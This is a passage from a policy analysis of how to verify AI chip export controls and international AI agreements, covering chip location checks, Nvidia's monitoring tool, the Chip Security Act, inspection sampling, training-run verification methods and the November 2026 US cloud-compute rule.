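Internet traffic takes detours, so a verifier might assume from experience that each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to only 60 km of distance. If a smuggler used a private, direct fibre line, that millisecond could correspond to 100 km, and a chip 100 km away would appear to be 60 km away. Avellar and Grunewald list this trick and the opposite one, sending replies by a roundabout route. The added delay cannot make a distant chip look near, but it can hide the chip's location if the verifier is used to ignoring slow replies. Avellar and Grunewald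 add that an adversary who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the timings directly.

Stolen keys are the most serious weakness. If a smuggler extracts a chip's secret key before shipping the chip to China, a cheap computer left in Malaysia can use the key to sign every challenge on time, and the chip would appear never to have moved. A smuggler who owns the chip can spend years extracting the key. Each chip has its own key, so opening chips one at a time might be too slow or expensive. A flaw that exposed the keys of every chip of a given model, or a theft of keys from the manufacturer, would be far worse.

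Avellar and Grunewald suggest making evasion harder by registering each chip at a specific location and placing more servers near countries where diversion is likely. IAPS thinks that, with a registry, faking locations on a large scale would probably be impractical for most non-state adversaries. That seems plausible for shell companies and resellers, but it offers little reassurance under a treaty, where the suspected violator is a state.

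### Chips that do not answer

Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip cannot answer a challenge while it is still in its box, so the method reveals little between export and installation, when a shell company would probably divert the chips. BIS could reduce this gap by giving each buyer a deadline, say 60 days after delivery, for the first reply. A chip that missed it would count as silent, even if the owner said it was still in a warehouse. The alleged Super Micro replicas, for example, could never have replied, so the owner would have had to explain why thousands of servers were idle, and an inspector would have had a reason to switch some on.

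Some honest owners keep their chips off the internet, for example to protect government or medical data. They could pass challenges through a gateway, but this adds delay and creates a connection they wanted to avoid, so visits may suit them better.

Older chips are a temporary problem, though one that may last for years. Nvidia's monitoring service can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but it offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could extend location checks to at least some older chips through a software update. But the owner would have to install the update, and an owner who has already sold the chips will not do so.

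Maintenance and network faults would also cause false alarms. If they made one chip in 1,000 fail its daily check, a registry of 1 million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. BIS could ignore chips that stop responding for less than two weeks, since a permanently diverted chip would still not be responding by then, unless the smuggler has its key. Alarms from the same building would usually share a cause, so one phone call might explain thousands of them. A sudden change in a chip's usual response delay can also suggest that someone has moved it, but IAPS warns that changes to a data centre's connections can have the same effect.

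Even with a two-week wait, daily checks would detect chips that leave for six months and then return, which an inspector could easily miss. The checks would also raise the alarm while a short-lived shell company still existed.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams data on power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can report on the machine but not change its settings. The tool is free, and anyone can inspect the agent's source code.

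Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check each supported chip, daily or on demand. The chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a key stored inside it. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass establishes that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't establish where the chip is.

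TechSpot reports that the software can show where each chip is physically operating. In Nvidia's description, the customer's screen groups machines by the site where they were enrolled. An auditor who sees only that label has just the owner's claim about location. Nvidia could provide evidence by measuring delays to its own servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

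Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in product, which makes it weak as enforcement. Honest customers may install it to help run their data centres, but smugglers will not. As long as most honest customers do not install it either, its absence is no reason for suspicion. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia also cannot use it to switch off a chip that turns up in China.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia tightened its policy, saying it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It would also continue its own post-shipment visits. Megaspeed is the kind of customer the requirement would cover. But Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure. The announcement also mentions no buyers other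 than neoclouds, so a shell company that orders a few servers from a reseller may escape the requirement.

Coverage is still small. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all were abroad, they would be about 1% of a registry of 10 million exported chips, far too few to save inspectors much work.

### Objections to tracking

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to argue that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. That objection is now hard to sustain, because Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia also now advertises its own tool as a way to combat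 smuggling. Still, nobody has shown how well tracking works on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

A second objection is that location checks could make chips less secure, since any chip that accepts outside messages can be attacked through them. Foreign buyers may also fear that the tracking feature hides a "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off their chips. Nvidia has tried to address this by making its agent read-only and publishing the code. A location check also needs only a narrow connection to the part of the chip that signs challenges. Still, the fear has some basis, because IAPS says regulators could one day disable or slow down chips whose location they cannot verify. This would make smuggled chips much less valuable, but it would also require the remote control that buyers fear.

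Buyers may also object to surveillance. Fleet Intelligence records how busy the chips are, which a company might not want its supplier or a foreign government to know. Supporters can reply that a timing check doesn't need this information. It reveals a chip's identity and rough location, and IAPS describes it as a way for owners to prove a claim about where their chips are without letting anyone monitor them invasively. The objection therefore applies more to Nvidia's full monitoring package than to timing checks alone.

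American companies could lose sales to foreign competitors if tracking makes their chips less attractive. IAPS argues that tracking could increase trade, because governments that can locate individual chips have less need to ban or license exports to whole countries. That benefit depends on governments relaxing their rules. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that BIS instead tightened its rules in November 2026, requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

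The burden on honest buyers seems to come more from licensing than from tracking. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that under the licence rules, customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

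### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. An earlier version allowed 180 days.

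The committee's definition of the mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical security measures. It explicitly lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination, so the mechanism does not have to be in the chip, despite its name. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanisms to require and could therefore comply with the law through physical inspections alone.

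Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. The department could still require random dates, but an announced annual audit might also satisfy the law.

The bill has three other provisions that would affect inspectors:

- Within a year, the department would have to issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or shows evidence of tampering. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, which should filter out many false alarms.
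- The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could then take another two years to require them, so they might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment.
- The department would be allowed, but not obliged, to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip. Without such a registry, inspectors could not work out which chips are silent.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET's Jacob Feldgoise says that a method of checking where chips are must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and timing checks currently qualify. CSET considers video inspections, mailed-in chips and inventory software not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald are less strict about mailed-in chips. CSET's test matters for the law because Eastland reports that the bill would accept either location tracking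 or "inventory monitoring". If the Commerce Department accepted software that only repeats what the owner has entered, every exporter could comply without anyone checking where a chip is.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill included it in November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland's sources said that the text had changed little and expected its release within days. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in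 December, the first requirement might not come until December 2027.

### Sending inspectors to the silent chips

Monitoring helps inspectors most by separating registered chips that respond from those that do not. Suppose that 950,000 of 1 million registered chips respond reliably, 50,000 are unresponsive, and someone has diverted 10,000 of the unresponsive ones. One in five unresponsive chips is then missing, so the chance that 11 random checks of unresponsive chips all miss the diversion is 0.8^11, or about 9%. Inspectors therefore need only 11 checks to have better than 90% confidence of detecting the diversion, compared with 229 without monitoring.

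Checking only silent chips cuts the number of checks to about a twentieth for both larger and smaller diversions, because a twentieth of the chips are silent. If only 100 chips are missing, inspectors need about 1,150 checks of silent chips instead of 23,000 checks of the whole registry. If a fifth of the chips were silent, inspectors would need about 45 checks to find the larger diversion. Inspectors therefore need far fewer checks when honest owners keep their chips online.

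Each check may be harder, though, because a silent chip could be in a warehouse, in transit or broken. In this example, four out of five silent chips have an innocent explanation that someone has to confirm.

Monitoring helps even more when the missing chips all come from one place. In the earlier example of 1,000 foreign sites, 200 random visits a year had a 20% chance of finding the one site that a smuggler had emptied. Suppose 50 sites, including the emptied one, have sent no signal for more than two weeks. Four or five officers could visit all 50 in about three months and would be certain to reach the emptied site.

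All of this assumes that a diverted chip cannot answer. If smugglers have stolen the keys of all 10,000 missing chips, those chips are among the 950,000 that answer and seem to be in place, so visiting silent chips will not find them. Inspectors would need 218 random checks of the answering chips for a 90% chance of finding one. Adding the 11 checks of silent chips brings the total to 229, so an agency that wants 90% confidence whether or not smugglers have the keys saves no inspections.

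A smaller sample of answering chips is a sensible compromise. With 50 checks each half-year, inspectors would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 chips in that half-year, and about an 88% chance over two years. Checks of silent chips would bring the total to 61 per half-year, about a quarter of the original number. Inspectors would have to examine the chip itself, since a computer holding a stolen key can pass any remote test. Even one discovery would be valuable, because it would show BIS that someone had broken the system and that it could no longer trust replies from similar chips.

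Smugglers also have to consider this risk in advance, because an inspector could ask at any time to see any chip that answers the location checks. Without inspections, someone who has stolen a chip's key can use the chip in China indefinitely.

### Costs per chip

Timing checks are cheap because nobody has to travel. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is higher, at under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The table uses their figures, excluding the one-off firmware cost, and again assumes $10,000 per site visit. It covers a registry of 10 million chips at 1,000 sites, one of which a smuggler has emptied. The table's mail-in option is based on CNAS's 2023 proposal.

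| Method | Cost a year | Cost per registered chip | Chance of finding the emptied site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 random site visits | $9 million | $0.90 | 90% |
| 5,000 chips mailed in | $11.8 million | $1.18 | 99% |
| Timing checks and visits to 50 silent sites | $3–13 million | $0.30–1.30 | Nearly 100%, or zero if the smuggler has the keys |
| The same, plus 50 random visits to other sites | $3.5–13.5 million | $0.35–1.35 | Nearly 100%, or 5% if the smuggler has the keys |

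The methods cost about the same per chip, and any of them would add very little to the price of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Timing checks have the advantage of revealing missing chips within weeks, and their server costs need not rise much as the number of chips grows. The figures do not include the time owners spend installing software and explaining why chips fail to respond, which could cost more than the servers.

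CSET compared the two methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks, Feldgoise told Tavenner. This strongly supports using timing checks as the routine method, provided the scenarios adequately accounted for smugglers who can fake replies. In the table, the random visits that guard against such smugglers add only $500,000 a year, or five cents per chip. Feldgoise also recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

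## Checking what a data centre's chips compute

An inspector in a server hall can see that the machines are running but not what they are computing. A forbidden model and a permitted one can use the same hardware and differ only in their code and data. Random inspections therefore need a continuous work log that the operator cannot secretly change. Researchers have designed several systems for keeping such a log and tested some of their parts, but nobody has shown a complete system working in a data centre.

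### Saved weights and training transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for large training runs that combines records on the chips with random inspections. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the basic software that controls it) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner keeps the copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other data would produce, and stores it on the chip or sends it to a server the inspectors trust.
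2. The developer keeps a training transcript for each run. This contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw it, and complete copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. The inspectors receive hashes of these files, not the files themselves.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
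4. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights. A computer that both sides trust repeats a few stretches of the run, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results with the saved weights.

If the transcript passes, the inspectors can check the run against many kinds of rule, such as a limit on total computing, a ban on certain training data or a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

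The snapshots come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its firmware, but most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide, so inspectors have to examine the chips physically. The hashes stay on record, so inspectors don't have to visit during the run.

Many older chips lack the necessary security features and could not take part. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and inspectors could draw conclusions only about the rest.

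### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an owner has *C* chips, each performing *a* operations a day, and a forbidden run takes *H* operations spread over *T* days. The run needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is *q* = *H*/(*aTC*). If each chip saves an average of *f* snapshots a day and inspectors come every *Tm* days, the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot between visits is *w* = 1 − e^(−*f* × *Tm*). Checking one randomly chosen chip therefore finds evidence of the run with probability *qw*.

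If inspectors check n chips in each round, they check n × T/Tm over the whole run. With qw in place of the share of missing chips, the earlier sampling formula becomes Shavit's:

n = (Tm/T) × ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − qw)

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can perform about 8.6 × 10^19 a day, so the run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, q is 0.31%. With a snapshot every ten days on average and an inspection every 30 days, w is 95%. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must check about 63 chips a month, or 771 a year. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

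| Change from the example | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|
| None | 771 |
| One snapshot a day | 732 |
| One snapshot every 100 days | 2,829 |
| The same run in 60 days, on 1,910 chips | 765 |
| An owner with 10 million chips | 77,200 |
| A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations | 60 |

More frequent snapshots achieve little once nearly every chip in the run has saved one, and they take up computing time because the other chips may have to wait. The length of the run hardly affects the probability of detection, as in the earlier treaty example. Shavit calculates that making a run 100 times as long lowers that probability by less than 5%.

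The number of chips matters much more. Several owners could each contribute a few chips to the same run, on their own or at a government's direction, so inspectors under a treaty would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimates that 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. But 1,000 chips per inspector may be optimistic when the chips are in racks that can't be mailed to inspectors.

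The 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation if the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by setting H to half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

### Faking a transcript

The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise a forbidden run from one snapshot, which they can do only if the developer cannot fake a transcript. Shavit adapted the idea of a transcript from "proof of learning", a method for proving that someone trained a particular model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool the original method. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, who knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing for the forgery than for the run.

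Two rules would make forgery harder. One would require the developer to start every run from random weights generated in a known way, which would prevent it from presenting one long run as several short ones. The other would require it to submit hashes of its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot know which weights the chips will save. The second rule is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts at a task and so does not exist before training. Shavit left finding an efficient and provably secure check to later research.

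### Recording the traffic

Later designs move the recording outside the chip so they can work with hardware already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify how thousands of chips are used. One relies on security features in the chips. Two use outside devices: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

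In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) instead propose putting taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. Their device hashes everything that enters or leaves. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same result. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of including at least one, however much traffic there is.

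Those odds are good for catching an operator who secretly serves customers all year, but poor for catching one who smuggles out a single model. In their example, a cluster of 100,000 chips sends out about 40 gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model would account for only 25 seconds of the year's traffic. The same 3,200 challenges would have about a 0.25% chance of hitting it. The auditor would also have to screen all the stored data for anything that doesn't look like ordinary output, or find the hidden training in some other way.

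The operator could also hide a model inside ordinary answers. Repeating a computation often gives slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate small deviations. The operator can use these to carry about 0.1 bits of secret data per token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could smuggle out a terabyte in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues consider this the largest remaining leak through the device. They assume that someone guards the building against other cables and radio links.

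The operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about €22.5 million of hard drives to store a year of data, which the paper estimates is under 1% of the data centre's cost. The storage estimate is deliberately high because it assumes no compression and a separate packet for every token.

### Compute accounting

Hidden training also uses chip time. In compute accounting, the operator registers every job, inspectors check that the register is accurate, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking the register partly by re-running declared jobs in a data centre that all parties trust.

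The accounts have to be quite accurate, because a training run may use only a small share of a site's yearly capacity. A site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days a year. If chips work at 40% of their top speed during training, the run in Shavit's example takes about 286,000 chip-days, or 8% of the site's yearly capacity. At a site with 100,000 chips, it takes 0.8%.

If the operator covers the hidden run by inventing jobs, inspectors can expose it by re-running a small random sample of the declared work. If 8% of that work is invented, 28 samples have a 90% chance of including some of it, provided each job's chance of being chosen is proportional to its size. If each sample is 1,000 chip-hours of work, the re-runs use about as much computing as three chips provide in a year. At the larger site, inspectors would need 287 samples, which would use about as much as 33 chips provide in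 a year.

An operator could instead exaggerate how long real jobs take. If the operator of the smaller site declares 10% more chip-time than its jobs need, this frees about 332,000 chip-days, enough for the forbidden run. A re-run would still confirm that the jobs were real and produced the declared results. Inspectors would notice the exaggeration only if they knew how fast the jobs could have run, and the operator could show them deliberately slow code. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable speed, and the power use that goes with it, still needs research.

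The table compares the four designs.

| Design | What it records continuously | What inspectors check at random | What both sides must trust | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Snapshots of weights and full transcripts | Chips, and stretches of training runs | Chip firmware and a shared computer for re-runs | Design only |
| Baker and colleagues | Traffic between chips, or power use | Parts of declared jobs | Taps or sensors, and secure computers for analysis | Many components not yet built or stress-tested |
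| Scher and Thiergart | A register of chip activity | Parts of declared jobs | A shared data centre for re-runs | Most methods need years of research |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of all traffic in and out | Individual records | The facility for re-runs, but no single processor in the tap | Software simulation, no hardware |

All four are still designs, so nobody knows how much they would slow a working data centre. The simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while their example cluster sends roughly 320 gigabits a second. Commercial equipment already does similar filtering at more than 100 gigabits a second, so speed is probably a smaller obstacle than security.

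### Power meters

Researchers have made more experimental progress with power meters. These could help inspectors check whether a site that claims only to run finished models (inference) is secretly training models.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces of training, inference and non-AI work. Their software told the three apart with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. They also disguised training as inference in four ways. A version of the software trained to resist such disguises still detected at least 99% of the training for three of them.

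A monitor can learn what the declared work looks like and flag anything else, instead of learning what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 10,000 chips gave false alarms at that rate, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but a large site would need some way to filter out false alarms.

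The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recording and see enough of the code to know what the chip was running. This is a good use of a visit because one supervised recording might support months of automatic monitoring, although nobody has shown that power patterns stay stable that long.

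Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the use of a single power meter for a whole site. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who drastically varied the work in each cycle could hide the training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%.

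These results are promising for such a simple device, but no one has yet tried the method on a real data centre. It also detects only the rhythm of the work, so other jobs with a similar rhythm would trigger it. Where the rules allow some training, a power meter cannot show whether a run is permitted, so inspectors would still need transcripts.

### Repeating a computation exactly

Chips round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Inspectors therefore usually have to accept a re-run that only approximately matches the original, which leaves room for hidden messages or undeclared software changes.

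Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an auditor can exactly reproduce the results of common inference software if the auditor has enough information about the original computation and the software avoids certain operations. The operator does not have to use slower settings. The auditor can use different hardware, because a program can imitate several kinds of Nvidia chip. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, used an ordinary processor to exactly reproduce matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia chips, not including the newer Blackwell.

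This makes exact checks of inference look achievable. Training is harder to check because thousands of chips combine their results at every step. Matrix multiplication is the largest part of the training computation, but an exact re-run would also have to reproduce the order in which the chips combined their results.

### Keeping models secret

A developer will not want to show its model or data to a rival's inspectors, so most designs do the re-runs on a computer that both sides trust. The inspectors need to be sure that it reports results accurately, and the developer needs to be sure that it leaks nothing. Shavit suggests a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage, which both sides would guard together if they could not agree on a third party. Scher and Thiergart call the necessary shared infrastructure "a tall order". Cryptographic methods can in principle prove that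 a computation is correct without revealing the data, but they are far too slow for large training runs.

The trusted part could instead sit next to each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. Opening the case would erase the secret keys stored inside. The second processor could certify that a run stayed below a limit without revealing the exact figure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident some version is possible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

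Hashes can leak information too. If each hash covers a single token, an auditor can hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by including at least ten tokens in each hash.

### Small, scattered and undeclared training

All these methods work best on large runs at known sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits far below the size of the runs in Shavit's example. The draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

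Sixteen H100s at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach the upper limit, but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The rule on chip numbers therefore does much more to prevent banned runs than to prevent unapproved ones. A hundred such groups working together could in principle reach the upper limit in 18 days. Slow connections between the groups would delay them, but methods for training across distant sites are improving. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

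Shavit's sampling works across many sites as long as every chip is on the registry. An undeclared data centre has no taps, meters or transcripts for inspectors to check, so they would have to trace its chips from the factory. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make suitably advanced chips in 2023. The interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work that Baker and colleagues describe could also help and need little new technology.

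### Rules on running finished models

A government may also want to control what people do with a finished model. Inspectors can use the same records to re-run a sample of a model's answers and confirm which model produced them. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone with a copy can run it at an unmonitored site. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely, which works only if nobody has already taken a copy.

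They also propose a physical way to allow inference while preventing large training runs. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A slow connection can easily carry the text that goes in and out during inference, but the chips in a large training run must exchange far more data. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, though someone would have to make sure nobody adds a faster cable between visits.

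The limit is more effective against large runs than small ones. At 40% of top speed, 128 H100s would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but less than eight months for one of 10^24. The groups could also generate practice material for reinforcement learning and send it to a training site elsewhere, since that material is mostly text.

### Switching chips off

If none of these methods is ready when a government needs one, inspectors can watch the operator switch off the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors initially have ongoing access to the chips.

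Inspectors would count the servers, watch staff disconnect the power, and seal the racks and an electricity meter, much as nuclear inspectors seal equipment. On later visits they would check the seals, repeat the count and read the meter. Running 10,000 H100s for 90 days takes about 15 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone, which would be obvious on a meter that should have barely moved. The inspectors would need no information about the models, and the operator would have no secrets to protect.

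A broken seal is lasting evidence, so even a yearly visit could reveal that someone had used the chips. To stop a 90-day run, inspectors would still need roughly monthly visits or remote meter readings.

The main drawback is cost. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, keeping 10,000 chips idle costs about $720,000 a day, or $263 million a year. Few owners would accept this for long, but it could be worthwhile during a short crisis or for the part of a site whose work the operator cannot account for. A cheaper option is to remove only the fast cables between groups of servers, so the owner can still use the chips for smaller jobs.

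## Checking who uses rented cloud compute

Counting or locating chips does not reveal who rents them over the internet. Alibaba, for example, reportedly rented chips in Malaysia this way. To identify renters, a government needs the cloud company's customer records. The United States began to require checks on those customers in November 2026. But a customer who rents a moderate number of chips from each of several companies can still go unnoticed unless someone combines the companies' records.

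### What the November 2026 rule requires

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the user.

The new rule applies to the chips rather than the service. Its main provision, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to have a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them gives, or will give, restricted companies more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. A company is restricted if it has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

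Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832. The threshold is exceeded by 758 H100s or four GB300 racks.

The threshold limits how much computing a customer can use at once, not how much it uses in total. A customer that rents 757 H100s stays below it even if it keeps them for a full year. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could finish the training run in Shavit's example in just over a year.

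Several other provisions are meant to prevent evasion:

- **Linked data centres.** The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as a unified whole, including over digital links. A provider cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's chips between two connected sites.
- **Indirect customers.** According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
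- **Customer checks.** Exporters have to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale.
- **Changes of use.** A data centre that later starts providing this much computing to a restricted company needs BIS's permission, even if it had no part in the original export. Those that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

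The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

The same rule adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files a monthly report. The report includes the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to a separate article in the National Law Review (2026). The reports describe shipments, so BIS will not learn from them who later rents the chips.

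Neither that article nor Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions any new right for BIS to inspect a data centre or audit its customer records. Katten, a law firm, advises data centre owners and lenders to put audit rights in their contracts. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data centres applying for advance approval under an earlier programme had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers. The new rule abolishes that programme.

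### What to record and what to sample

A provider's scheduling software assigns chips to customer accounts and reassigns them when a job ends. The chips don't show who used them a month earlier, so the provider has to log allocations continuously. If it sent a hash of each day's log to an outside party, it couldn't rewrite the log undetected just before an audit, but it could still record false entries.

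Contracts, ownership documents and invoices last longer, so auditors can examine a sample of them later. The largest customers are few enough that an auditor could check who owns each one. A provider with 10,000 H100s can have at most 13 customers using 758 or more at once. Sampling is more useful for smaller accounts, some of which may belong to shell companies working for the same owner.

### A provisioning audit step by step

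A compute provisioning audit compares the computing that a provider says it sold with the computing that its chips could have supplied. Suppose an auditor examines a 30-day month at the provider with 10,000 H100s:

1. The auditor confirms the number of chips from the registry and a random physical check. Together the chips could supply 7.2 million chip-hours in the month.
2. The allocation log gives each customer's chip-hours and the most chips it used at once. One customer used 700 chips all month, or 504,000 chip-hours.
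3. The auditor compares this with the bills. At $3 per chip-hour, the customer should have paid about $1.5 million, and the payment should have come from the company named on the account.
4. The auditor converts the usage into computing power. The 700 chips have an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million, just below the threshold. At 40% of top speed, they could have performed about 7 × 10^23 operations in the month.
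5. Finally, the auditor adds up all customers' chip-hours, the provider's own use, repairs and idle time, and checks that the total matches the capacity.

Bills alone are not enough to tell whether a customer stayed within the threshold. A customer who used 1,400 chips for half the month would have the same bill as one who used 700 all month, but would have exceeded the threshold by a wide margin. Free credits, discounts and reserved but unused chips also make the bills differ from the log for innocent reasons.

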